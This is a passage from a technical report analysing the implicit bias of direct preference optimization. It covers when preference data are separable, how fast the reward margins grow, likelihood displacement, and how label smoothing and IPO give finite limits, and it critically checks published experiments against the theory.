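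Other work on classification supports the general claim. In *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021) minimise a logistic loss with added constants while limiting the length of the weight vector. As they relax the limit, the direction of the minimiser converges to a max-margin solution that does not depend on the constants. Multiplicative factors that differ between classes change this solution. A separate β for each pair would therefore change DPO's limiting direction, because it would rescale the Φ_i by different amounts, while a single β rescales them all equally.

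Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, study constant weights on the training examples, which affect the tail of the loss in the same way as exp(−b_i). They find that, for a linear model, bounded weights leave the max-margin limit and the 1/log t rate unchanged and affect only the constant in front of that rate.

The formula gives the wrong direction in the programming example when β = 1 and the pair with the minimum has an offset of 1. It then maximises the smaller of u₁ and 2u₂ + 1 over vectors of length at most 1. The solution is (1, 0), which would mean that w₂/w₁ tends to zero. Under gradient flow, the ratio is 0.53 at t = 1,000 and 0.51 at t = 1,000,000, and it tends to 1/2, as it did without the offset.

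In this case the offset brings the ratio closer to its limit, since the values without it were 0.60 and 0.55. The offset multiplies the second pair's late weight by e^(−1) ≈ 0.37, and the max-margin solution gives that pair 1/4 of the first pair's weight. Xu and colleagues' bound contains a term for the mismatch between the constant weights and those of the max-margin solution, and this term is smallest when the two sets of weights are equal.

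Offsets also weaken Assumption 1, because if every b_i is positive, Δθ = 0 satisfies it whatever the vectors are. For example, with a single parameter and two pairs with Φ₁ = 1, Φ₂ = −1 and offsets of 1, both margins are positive at the start, so the assumption holds. But the two gradients cancel, so Δθ stays at 0 and there is no direction to converge to. The theorem needs the stronger condition that some Δθ makes Φ_i·Δθ itself positive for every pair.

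None of this affects Sasaki and Sato's experiments, which all start at the reference model, and their bound on the number of support pairs explicitly assumes zero offsets. The correction matters when training starts from another model, or when the reference model lies outside the family that training can reach. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) gives an example of the second case, a version of DPO for multi-step decision problems that adds a constant to each pair's linear margin. The constant depends only on the reference policy, and the paper suggests tuning it as a hyperparameter.

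### From the linearised model to the network

For the linearised model, the formula for Δθ(T) is exact under gradient flow, and so is Lemma 1 when the offsets are zero. Applying them to the network introduces an error in each log-probability, which Cai and colleagues put at the order of ‖Δθ‖², provided the log-probabilities are smooth enough. However, Lemma 1 describes the limit as ‖Δθ‖ goes to infinity, where a first-order expansion is not guaranteed to be accurate.

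The lemma can still be informative if the network gets close to the max-margin direction while Δθ is small. Large gradients help. Let γ* be the maximum margin for the vectors Φ_i. In the linearised model, giving every pair a margin of at least M requires a parameter change of length at least M/γ*. If γ* is 100, a change of length 0.1 is enough for margins of 10. But even with large gradients, the direction converges at a logarithmic rate, so it may still be far from its limit when the parameter change is small. How well the linearisation holds in real DPO runs is an empirical question.

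The curvature of the loss shows what linearisation leaves out. For any model, the second derivative of the loss on one pair has two parts:

σ(m)σ(−m)·∇m∇mᵀ − σ(−m)·∇²m.

The first part also appears in logistic regression and is never negative. The second comes from the curvature of the margin. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* shows that this second part is absent for log-linear policies but can make the DPO loss non-convex for general policies. The second part does not shrink relative to the first as training goes on, because both coefficients are close to e^(−m) for large m. A small loss alone therefore does not make a network behave like its linearised version.

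Theorems about deep networks offer an approach that avoids linearisation. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) proves directional convergence under the exponential loss for networks whose outputs scale almost like a power of their parameters. The result requires a strong form of separability. The limit satisfies the KKT conditions of a margin problem, but for a nonlinear network those conditions do not guarantee the largest possible margin.

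Sasaki and Sato also assume separability, which they take as a standard condition from work on logistic regression and do not derive from properties of preference data.

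## When a preference dataset is separable

For a small dataset and fixed features, one can check directly whether the preference data are separable. For large language models they usually are, because the models have far more parameters than training pairs. A few kinds of contradiction in the data make separation impossible for any model.

### The exact criterion

For any finite list of difference vectors d_i, exactly one of these statements is true:

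- Some w gives w·d_i > 0 for every i.
- Some numbers λ_i ≥ 0, not all zero, give Σ λ_i d_i = 0.

Paul Gordan proved in 1873 that exactly one of two things is true. Either some vector w satisfies w·d_i > 0 for every i, or some non-negative weights λ_i, not all zero, satisfy Σ λ_i d_i = 0. Both can't be true, because the inner product of w with Σ λ_i d_i would then be both positive and zero. To show that one must be true, consider the convex set of all weighted averages of the d_i with non-negative weights. If this set contains the origin, the weights that produce it are the λ_i. Otherwise, let p be the point of the set closest to the origin. Then p·d_i ≥ ‖p‖² for every i, because otherwise a small step from p towards d_i would reach a point in the set closer to the origin. Since ‖p‖² > 0, p separates the data.

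The point p also gives the max-margin direction, and its distance from the origin is the maximum margin γ. For the vectors (2, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 3) from the earlier sections, p is (0.4, 0.8), so γ is about 0.89. Reversing the label of the third pair turns (3, 3) into (−3, −3), and the dataset is no longer separable because 1.5·(2, 0) + 3·(0, 1) + (−3, −3) = 0. The coefficients show which pairs contradict one another and in what proportions.

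### A free score for every response

In the lookup table, w·d is the winner's score minus the loser's, so separating the data means finding scores that put every winner above the response it beat.

The win graph has an arrow from each winning response to the response it beat. Scores that put every winner above its loser exist exactly when this graph has no directed cycle. If there is no cycle, we can sort the responses so that every arrow points down the list, and any scores that decrease down the list work. Around a cycle, each response wins once and loses once, so the difference vectors sum to zero and no scores can put every winner above its loser.

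Long before DPO, statisticians studied the closely related question of when the Bradley-Terry model has finite best-fitting scores. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, restate Lester Ford's 1957 answer that the scores are finite unless the competitors can be divided into two groups such that one group won every game between them. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) also credits Ernst Zermelo, who published on the problem in 1929. In graph terms, the win graph must be strongly connected, which means that a path of arrows leads from every competitor to every other (*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, 2026).

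DPO never compares responses to different prompts, so Ford's condition must hold for each prompt separately. A prompt with two responses and one judgement always fails it. More judgements help only if some of them disagree. If A beats B with probability 0.88, ten independent judges are unanimous 28% of the time, and 24 judges are needed for a 95% chance of at least one dissent.

A dataset can fail Ford's condition without being separable. Butler and Whelan use three categories from the theory of logistic regression: complete separation, which this report calls separability; overlap, where the scores are finite; and quasi-complete separation, which lies between the two. Three responses are enough to construct an example of each.

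| Comparisons | Cycles | Fitted probabilities | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B, B beats C | none | 1 for A over B and for B over C | complete separation |
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | all three responses | 1/2 for every pair | overlap |
| A beats B, B beats A, A beats C | A and B only | 1/2 for A over B, 1 for either over C | quasi-complete separation |

For the ranking in the top row, the hard-margin scores are 1, 0 and −1, and both margins grow like log t. Adding the comparison "A beats C" would not change the limit, because its margin is already twice as large as the other two.

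In the three-pair cycle, every pair has weight one half at the reference model, so the gradients cancel and training never changes the model. The average loss there is log 2, which is already its minimum because the three margins always sum to zero and the loss is convex.

In the mixed case, A and B end up with equal scores while the gap between them and C grows without limit, as Ji and Telgarsky's theorem for partly separable data predicts. B was never compared with C, but its fitted probability of beating C approaches 1 because B beat A and A beat C.

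These cases matter for theorems stating that DPO has a single optimum. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) states such a result for any matrix of preference probabilities. Its proof relies on strict convexity, which rules out two optima but doesn't guarantee that one exists. A finite optimum exists if every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the probabilities are all 0 or 1 and follow a strict ranking, the scores diverge to infinity.

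### Why large models make separability likely

Many preference datasets contain one pair per prompt. *ZEPHYR* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes a chat model with 7 billion parameters trained on such data. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers chose the response with the highest mean score and took one of the other three at random as the rejected one. With one pair per prompt, the win graph consists of isolated arrows, so a lookup table can separate the data whatever the labels are.

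Several pairs per prompt are equally safe if they all come from one ranking, because the preferred response in each pair is always the higher-ranked one, so the pairs can't form a cycle. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Pairs* that splitting rankings into independent pairs can introduce conflicting supervision, but when the pairs come from one ranking, any conflict has to come from parameters that the responses share.

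Real networks share parameters across responses, so the lookup table is only a guide. More generally, if the vectors d_i are linearly independent, the equations w·d_i = 1 have a solution w that gives every pair a margin of 1. Reversing any of the labels leaves the vectors independent, so the pairs are separable under every labelling.

Independence requires at least as many trainable parameters as pairs. Zephyr had roughly 100,000 parameters for each pair, which makes independence possible but doesn't guarantee it. Separability is a weaker condition than independence. For example, the vectors (2, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 3) are separable, although any three vectors in a plane are dependent.

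When pairs outnumber parameters, separability depends on the labels. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many labellings a linear classifier can fit. Reversing the label of a pair turns d into −d, so n pairs have 2ⁿ possible labellings. Suppose the vectors have p dimensions and are in general position, which means that no p of them (or fewer) are linearly dependent. The number of separable labellings is then

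2 · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, p−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b objects out of a.

We can check the formula on the three pairs among A, B and C. The entries of each difference vector sum to zero, so the three vectors lie in a plane. With n = 3 and p = 2, the formula gives 6. This matches a direct count, in which six of the eight ways to label the pairs are rankings and two are cycles.

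Dividing Cover's count by 2ⁿ gives the probability that random labels are separable. This probability is 1 when n ≤ p and exactly 1/2 when n = 2p. For large p, it drops steeply near n = 2p. With 1,000 parameters, it is 98.9% for 1,900 pairs and 1.5% for 2,100.

Real labels are not random, and if they follow the features closely, far fewer parameters are enough to separate the data. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines an extreme case in which one fixed model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. It shows that a single feature predicts the labels almost perfectly if nearly all chosen responses have it and nearly all rejected ones lack it.

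Suppose every chosen response opens with a greeting and no rejected one does. A positive weight on the greeting then separates all the pairs, however many there are. If the greeting instead appears independently in 90% of chosen and 10% of rejected responses, that weight ranks 81% of the pairs correctly and 1% wrongly, and leaves 18% tied. The model needs other features to fit the remaining 19%.

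### What breaks separability

No model, linear or not, can separate a dataset with contradictory preferences for the same prompt. For given parameters, a model assigns each response one implicit reward, and a pair's margin is the preferred response's reward minus the other's. If a pair appears with both labels, or preferences form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), the margins involved sum to zero, so at least one is zero or negative. A pair of identical responses also makes a dataset inseparable, because its margin is always zero.

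A result in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference between consistent and contradictory labels. Ignoring interactions between responses, a gradient step raises a response's probability if its observed win rate is above the rate the model implies, and lowers it if the observed rate is below. A response that won its only comparison has an observed win rate of 1, so training keeps raising its probability. If it won one of two comparisons with the same rival, training stops pushing when the margin between them is zero.

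How often cycles occur depends on where the labels come from. They can't occur if a judge scores each response and the pairs follow the scores. They can occur when different pairs are judged on different attributes. Chen and colleagues took sets of four responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with scores on several attributes, and picked an attribute at random for each pair. After filtering, they had 118 cyclic cases (about 2%) and 4,924 "strongly transitive" ones, in which responses follow a ranking and preferences don't weaken as the distance in the ranking grows. The 2% is not an estimate for preference data in general, because switching attributes between pairs encourages cycles and the filter removed rankings that were not strongly transitive.

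Cycles can also run across prompts. Suppose a brief answer is preferred to a polite one for one prompt, a polite answer to a detailed one for another, and a detailed answer to a brief one for a third. A lookup table can fit all three preferences, but a model whose only features are the three styles can't, because the difference vectors sum to zero. The model would need features that combine style with the topic of the prompt.

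Some models have too few features to separate some preference pairs. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyses a bag-of-words policy, which gives each token one weight and ignores word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" therefore have the same features, so their difference vector is zero.

Training only the last layer can also leave too few dimensions to separate the data. When "Yes" and "No" are the only answers, the difference vectors have as many dimensions as the final hidden state. Cover's formula implies that, with 4,096 dimensions, a dataset of many more than 8,192 randomly labelled pairs would almost never be separable.

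### Wrong labels that a model can memorise

A wrong label does not by itself make a preference dataset inseparable. Suppose ten pairs share a feature that marks the better response, and nine of them are labelled correctly. The chosen response's value for this feature minus the rejected response's is 1 for those nine pairs and −1 for the tenth, so no weight on this feature alone gives every pair a positive margin. But if each pair also has a feature of its own, such as a rare name that appears only in its chosen response, then a positive weight on the shared feature and a larger weight on the tenth pair's own feature give all ten pairs a positive margin.

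The individual features solve the problem. If each contributes 1 to its own pair's difference vector, the hard-margin solution has these weights:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Shared by all ten pairs | 0.73 |
| Individual, for each correctly labelled pair | 0.27 |
| Individual, for the wrongly labelled pair | 1.73 |

Every pair then has a margin of 1, which is 0.73 + 0.27 for the correctly labelled pairs and −0.73 + 1.73 for the wrongly labelled one. In this example the individual weights equal the coefficients α_i from the KKT conditions, so the wrongly labelled pair has more than six times as much weight in the solution as any correctly labelled one.

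The data would still be separable if five of the ten labels were wrong, or if all ten came from coin flips. A perfect fit to the training pairs is therefore no evidence that the labels are correct, or even that they follow a common standard.

### Evidence from trained models

A language model can fit a real preference dataset completely. In 2023, Tunstall and colleagues trained Zephyr with β = 0.1 and reported perfect accuracy on the training set after one epoch of DPO. They described this as strong overfitting, but it did not harm the model's performance on chat benchmarks.

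The best model had one epoch of supervised fine-tuning and three of DPO. It scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, while a version with one epoch of DPO scored 7.00. But longer DPO training reduced performance when supervised fine-tuning had lasted more than one epoch.

Perfect accuracy shows that the network can rank every training pair correctly, but the max-margin result for the linearised model requires a direction that separates the gradient vectors Φ_i computed at the start of training. Sasaki and Sato provide indirect evidence that such a direction exists. They trained GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium for 1,000 epochs on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, and projected the vectors Φ_i onto the direction in which the parameters had moved.

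They then applied a bound that is valid only if the smallest of these projections is positive. If it is, the parameter change also separates all 100 pairs in the linearised model. Separation is easy here because even GPT-2 Small has more than a million parameters per pair, and the result does not show whether datasets with 100,000 pairs or more are separable.

### Positive margins and the policy's own ranking

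Tunstall and colleagues used Hugging Face's training library, which counts a pair as correct if its implicit reward margin is positive. The margin measures only the change from the reference model, so even when it is positive, the trained model may still give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one.

Suppose the chosen response has 250 tokens, the rejected one has 150, and the reference model gives each token a log-probability of −1. The log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are then −100. If training raises them by 50, the margin at β = 0.1 is 5. The pair counts as correct and has almost no further influence on training. But the log-odds are still −50, so the rejected response is e⁵⁰ times as likely as the chosen one.

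If every margin grows without bound, the log-ratio gap for each pair eventually exceeds any finite log-probability advantage that the rejected response has under the reference model, and the policy then ranks every chosen response above the rejected one. After only a few epochs, the sign of the margin and the policy's ranking can disagree on many pairs.

A policy may hardly ever produce the chosen response, even when it ranks that response above the rejected one. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* shows how this happens in the bag-of-words policy. The vocabulary is "good", "day" and "bad", and all nine two-word responses start out equally likely. The chosen response is "good day" and the rejected one is "bad day". Training raises the weight of "good" by an amount a, lowers the weight of "bad" by the same amount and leaves the weight of "day" unchanged.

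The probability of "good day" rises from 11% to about 16%, then falls towards zero. At a = 5 it is 0.7%, although "good day" is by then about 22,000 times as likely as "bad day". "Good good", which never appeared in the data, has a probability of 98.7%.

Kim and colleagues observed a related effect in a language model. One gradient step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. When they took one step on a whole dataset, many of the chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this to similarities in meaning between responses, which cause the update for one pair to affect the responses in another.

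## Whether the margins grow without bound

Soudry and colleagues proved that on separable data every margin grows to infinity, but only as fast as the logarithm of training time. This logarithmic rate can be derived from a single preference pair. In language models, the measured margins also keep growing, but most are far larger than the single-pair formula predicts.

### The growth law for one pair

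Take a log-linear policy that trains on one pair with difference vector d. In the derivation of Cai and colleagues, a step of gradient descent with step size η adds ηβσ(−βh)·d to the weights. The gap h is the inner product of d with the total change in the weights, so the step adds ηβσ(−βh)‖d‖² to h. If each step counts as η‖d‖² units of time, then for small steps

dh/dt = βσ(−βh).

To solve this, let u = exp(βh). Then σ(−βh) = 1/(1 + u), and u grows at the rate β²u/(1 + u). Moving u to one side and integrating gives

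u + log u = β²t + C.

Training that starts at the reference model has h = 0 and u = 1 at time 0, so C = 1. The near-miss pair in the programming example followed the same equation. Once u is large, log u is negligible beside it, which leaves u ≈ β²t and therefore

h ≈ (1/β) log(β²t).

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, derive the same law for a model with only two possible responses. For β = 0.1 it gives these values:

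| Time t | Gap h, exact | Gap h, late formula | Weight σ(−βh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 23.0 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 45.7 | 46.1 | 0.010 |
| 100,000 | 69.0 | 69.1 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000,000 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 0.00010 |

The gap h has no upper limit, but late in training each tenfold increase in time adds only (log 10)/β to it, or 23 for β = 0.1. A larger step size or a longer difference vector makes the process run faster, which late in training adds a constant to h. With β = 0.1, running 1,000 times faster adds 69.

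With many pairs, this is the late growth rate of the support pairs, and every other pair grows faster by the factor ŵ·d_i.

### The ceiling on the chosen response

The gap is the difference between two changes in log-probability:

h = [log π(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x)] − [log π(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)].

A log-probability can't exceed zero, so the first bracket is at most −log π_ref(y_w | x). If the reference model gives "blue" a probability of 0.6, raising it to 1 adds only 0.51 to the gap. Any further increase must come from lowering the probability of the rejected response. If h grows without bound, that probability must tend to zero.

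For long responses, the ceiling is too high to matter in a normal run. A chosen response of 250 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 per token could add up to 250 to the gap, or 25 to the margin at β = 0.1. Training could therefore reach a margin of 5 or 10 without making the rejected response any less likely.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* analyses the loss when every response has its own parameter and no response appears in two pairs. The loss is lowest when the total probability of the rejected responses goes to zero and every chosen response keeps a probability above zero, however small. A model could therefore minimise the loss while giving almost all its probability to responses that are not in the data.

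When gradient descent trains a lookup table of response scores, each step raises the chosen response's score, lowers the rejected response's score by the same amount and leaves all other scores unchanged. The chosen responses therefore end up with all the probability. They can lose probability only if responses share parameters.

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, give a different reason why DPO mostly lowers the probability of the rejected response. They treat the two ratios π/π_ref as free variables and find that the loss is less sensitive to the chosen ratio than to the rejected one whenever the gap h is positive. The sensitivities differ by a factor of exp(−h), which is the rejected ratio divided by the chosen one. This asymmetry depends on the choice of variables, because the derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities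 are equal and opposite at every gap. Training updates the network's parameters, not the ratios or log-probabilities directly, so the network's own gradients determine which response's probability changes more.

Sasaki and Sato recorded both log-probabilities during their 1,000-epoch run with GPT-2 Medium. The values are averages over the 100 training pairs, summed over the tokens of each response:

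| Epoch | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

Between epochs 1 and 1,000, the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widened by 117. The chosen responses could have risen by up to 247, but they fell by 61, while the rejected ones fell by 178.

The growth slows from about 0.43 per epoch before epoch 100 to 0.08 per epoch after it, but this is less of a slowdown than a logarithmic curve would show. A logarithmic curve would rise twice as much between epochs 1 and 100 as between epochs 100 and 1,000, whereas the measured gap grew by 42 and then by 75. Some of this difference is expected, because the formula for late training doesn't apply early on and the average includes pairs whose margins grow faster than those of the support pairs. Sasaki and Sato don't state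 their β. If it was 0.1, a support pair should gain 23 per tenfold increase in time, and the average pair gained about three times that after epoch 100. Three measurements are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

### Why the chosen response can fall too

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, calculate what one small step on one pair does to each response. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and let C = ηβσ(−m). To first order, the changes are

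- chosen: C(‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)
- rejected: C(g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

The gap changes by C‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever g_w·g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖². For example, if g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the chosen log-probability falls by C and the rejected one by 3C, so the gap grows by 2C.

Such overlap is common, because responses that share many tokens tend to have similar gradients. Yuan and colleagues also found that the rejected gradient is often longer than the chosen one, which makes both log-probabilities more likely to fall. On a dataset of summaries, however, both tended to rise in Mistral 7B, though they tended to fall in Llama-3 8B. A joint rise can't continue indefinitely, because the chosen response's log-probability can't exceed zero.

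Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement" and show that it doesn't require long responses or conflicts between pairs. After a round of supervised fine-tuning, they trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs, and most of the lost probability went to variants of the same word. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained.

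The effect can defeat the purpose of training. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes this general drift from two related patterns. In the first, both responses in the pair become less likely while probability concentrates on outputs that were already likely under the model. In the second, responses that were already unlikely lose a disproportionate amount of probability. The margin can keep growing in all three cases.

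### A gap of 1,540 where the formula gives 30

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane tested the growth law on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The data were correct and incorrect solutions to 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They set β to 0.1, used batches of four and limited sequences to 512 tokens. The optimiser was AdamW, with a learning rate that rose for 50 steps and then decayed along a cosine curve.

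For comparison, they also trained with identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss, (h − 1/(2τ))². This loss has its minimum at a finite gap, which is 5 because they set τ to 0.1.

After 2,000 steps the gap was 1,540 with DPO, while with IPO it oscillated near 5. What Xu and colleagues call the margin is on the scale of h, before multiplication by β, so a gap of 1,540 corresponds to an implicit reward margin of 154. They repeated the comparison on six more models:

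| Model | Gap with DPO | Gap with IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,540 | about 5 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 629 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 579 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 504 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 367 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 305 | 5.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 204 | 0.5 |

The paper is inconsistent about when these gaps were measured. The text gives 1,540 as the value at step 2,000, but a table gives it as the value at step 3,000. The paper also reports that the other six models trained for 1,000 steps, but lists them under step 3,000 too.

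DPO also produced much larger gaps than IPO on other data. The gap reached 465 with DPO and 0.4 with IPO on the full MATH training set, 257 and 8.5 on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), and 160 and 1.1 on MBPP (short Python programs). These results are strong evidence that DPO's gaps don't settle at a small finite value in runs of this length, and that the loss function is the cause.

The measurements are much weaker evidence for logarithmic growth. With β = 0.1 and each step counted as one unit of time, the late formula gives a gap of 30 at step 2,000, and the exact solution gives 29. The measured gap is 1,540, about 50 times larger. A different unit of time can't explain this, because a constant speed-up only adds a constant to h, and matching the measured gap would take a speed-up by a factor of about 4 × 10⁶⁵.

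Xu and colleagues don't say whether 1,540 is an average over pairs. It is unlikely to be a sum, because the same measurement gave about 5 for IPO, which is the target for a single pair, and a sum over 50 pairs would have been near 250. A mean is the most natural reading, although a few pairs with very large gaps could dominate it. A gap of 1,540 is possible, since over 512 tokens it amounts to a shift of about 3 in log-probability per token.

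A pair with such a gap can't widen it through its own gradient, because the pair's weight is about e^(−154), or 10⁻⁶⁷, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. Any further growth has to come from updates for other pairs that share its parameters, or from the optimiser, since Adam enlarges its steps relative to the gradient as gradients shrink. The linear theory lets the gaps of easy pairs grow faster than those of support pairs, but ŵ·d_i would have to average about 50 for the average gap to be 50 times the one-pair value.

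Xu and colleagues fitted the equation u + log u = at + c to the DPO curve with an R² of 0.85. This is modest support, because the curve rises smoothly, the equation has two free constants, and the decaying learning rate flattens any curve towards the end of a run. They also replace β with a fitted value, β_eff = β/4.4. If u = exp(β_eff·h), a must be about 8 × 10¹¹ for the curve to pass through 1,540 at step 2,000, whereas a is β² = 0.01 in the plain equation.

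The gap also varies widely between runs. With four random seeds, the gap at step 1,000 was 152, 348, 785 and 2,219 for DPO, and between 4.9 and 7.1 for IPO. The DPO values are about 7 to 100 times the exact solution's 21.8.

A smaller experiment conflicts with the one-pair equation more directly. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on prompts with two completions each, and the gap grew from 11 at step 50 to 156 at step 300. In the one-pair equation, the gap's growth only slows, so at a constant learning rate six times as many steps can produce at most six times the gap. The limit rises to eleven times if the learning rate rose over the first 50 steps, as in their main runs. The measured increase was fourteenfold. A logarithmic curve fitted better than a straight line with four or sixteen completions per prompt, but worse with eight. Xu and colleagues call this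 evidence consistent with logarithmic growth but inconclusive.

The gap was small in only one case, a dataset of 30 problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition. It was 15 after 3,000 steps, although batches of four would pass over the dataset about 400 times. The plain equation gives a gap of 33. Xu and colleagues attribute the low value to the model's inability to solve the problems, but the DPO loss doesn't depend on that ability, so the value remains unexplained if it refers to training pairs.

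The average gap can also grow while the gaps of some pairs shrink. On the full MATH set, Xu and colleagues tracked 50 hard training examples and counted those whose gap rose above 100 and later fell back below it. There were 4 with standard DPO and 47 when they multiplied the rejected response's term in the margin by 0.25. They attribute these drops to updates for hard pairs that reduce the margins of easy ones. This can also happen in a linear model when two difference vectors have a negative inner product, but on separable data every margin eventually recovers and grows.

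### Label smoothing and IPO give a finite limit

Label smoothing trains on each pair with both labels, giving the recorded label a weight of 1 − ε and the reversed label a weight of ε. The one-pair equation becomes

dh/dt = β[(1 − ε)σ(−βh) − εσ(βh)] = β[σ(−βh) − ε].

The second form follows because σ(−βh) and σ(βh) add up to 1. Growth stops when σ(−βh), the probability that the implicit reward gives to the wrong order, equals ε. This happens at

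h* = (1/β) log((1 − ε)/ε).

The gap grows when it is below h* and shrinks when it is above, so the limit is stable. For β = 0.1, h* is 46 when ε = 0.01, 29 when ε = 0.05 and 14 when ε = 0.2. Without smoothing, the gap has no limit because σ(−βh) is never zero. Subtracting a fixed target from the margin doesn't create a limit either, because it only shifts the argument of σ.

With IPO the limit comes from the loss itself, which rises again once the gap passes 1/(2τ). In the scaling that Xu and colleagues use, the one-pair equation is

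dh/dt = τ − 2τ²h,

and the distance from 1/(2τ) shrinks like exp(−2τ²t). They checked this by training with five values of τ:

| τ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted gap | 50 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Measured gap | 45.9 | 26.2 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.9 |

The average error is 33%, mostly because the measured gap at τ = 0.2 is twice the prediction. Xu and colleagues attribute this to measurement noise. The agreement is more impressive than the fit to the DPO curve because the prediction uses no constant fitted to these data.

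A finite limit also changes the final direction of the weights. Take two pairs with difference vectors (1, 0) and (2, 1). The max-margin direction is (1, 0), which gives the first pair a margin of 1 and the second a margin of 2. The second pair has no effect on this direction because its margin is larger. Under label smoothing or IPO, both pairs have the same target, and the only direction that gives them equal positive margins is (1, −1), 45 degrees away. The max-margin theorem therefore applies to DPO without smoothing but not to these variants.

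### Label noise, and when averaging over it is legitimate

Suppose that a fraction ε of the labels in a dataset are wrong. Xu and colleagues average the gradient over correct and wrong labels, which leads to the same equation as label smoothing and the same limit h*. They tested this by reversing labels in the MATH data. They had fitted β_eff = β/4.4 on the clean data and kept it fixed:

| Wrong labels ε | h* with β = 0.1 | h* with β_eff | Measured gap |
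|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 1,041 |
| 0.05 | 29 | 130 | 114 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 97 | 97 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 61 | 64 |

The drop from 1,041 to 114 is large given that only 25 of the 500 pairs (5%) had wrong labels. One constant also brings all three noisy values within about 15% of the prediction. With 10% wrong labels, the gaps on full MATH, GSM8K and MBPP were 44, 41 and 46, about twice the formula's 22. These gaps are similar even though the clean gaps on the same datasets differ by a factor of almost three, as one would expect if the noise rate, and not the speed of training, determined the result.

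The meaning of β_eff is less clear. Xu and colleagues define it as the speed at which a pair's gap grows, divided by σ(−βh), so it includes the length of the pair's gradient, the influence of all the other pairs and the effect of the optimiser on speed. Multiplying a speed by a positive constant can't move the point where the speed is zero. In the table, however, β_eff replaces β in the formula for h*, which multiplies the limit by 4.4. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that interference between pairs can shift the limit and that they can't predict β_eff in advance.

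Averaging over noise is exact when each pair appears with both labels in the right proportions, as in label smoothing or when many judges label the same pair. It is also a good approximation when the model has too few features to tell correctly and wrongly labelled pairs apart. In the earlier example with ten pairs and one wrong label, the margin stops growing at log 9, or about 2.2, if the model has only the shared feature.

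The averaging does not validly describe the limit of training when each pair has one fixed label and the model can memorise the wrong labels, as it could in that example if each pair also had its own feature. Xu and colleagues describe their averaging as exact for large samples, but a larger sample doesn't help if the model still has more parameters than the sample has pairs.

Their experiment is such a case, since LoRA on a model of this size trains many more than 500 parameters. Even so, the averaged equation describes the results better than full memorisation does. With 5% wrong labels, the average gap in the true order was 114. It would have been about 940 if the model had fitted all the labels, right and wrong, with gaps as large as on clean data. The runs were probably too short for full memorisation. The model first learns features that many pairs share, where wrong labels cancel part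 of the signal, and only later fits individual pairs. If the pairs are separable, much longer training should make the gaps grow again, but Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

For IPO, it hardly matters whether the model averages over label noise or memorises every label. The predicted average gap is (1 − 2ε)/(2τ) either way, because memorising gives correctly labelled pairs a gap of 1/(2τ) and mislabelled pairs a gap of −1/(2τ).

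Im and Li's *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* analyses a finite number of training steps instead of the limit. The finite case is more relevant to runs of one to three epochs.
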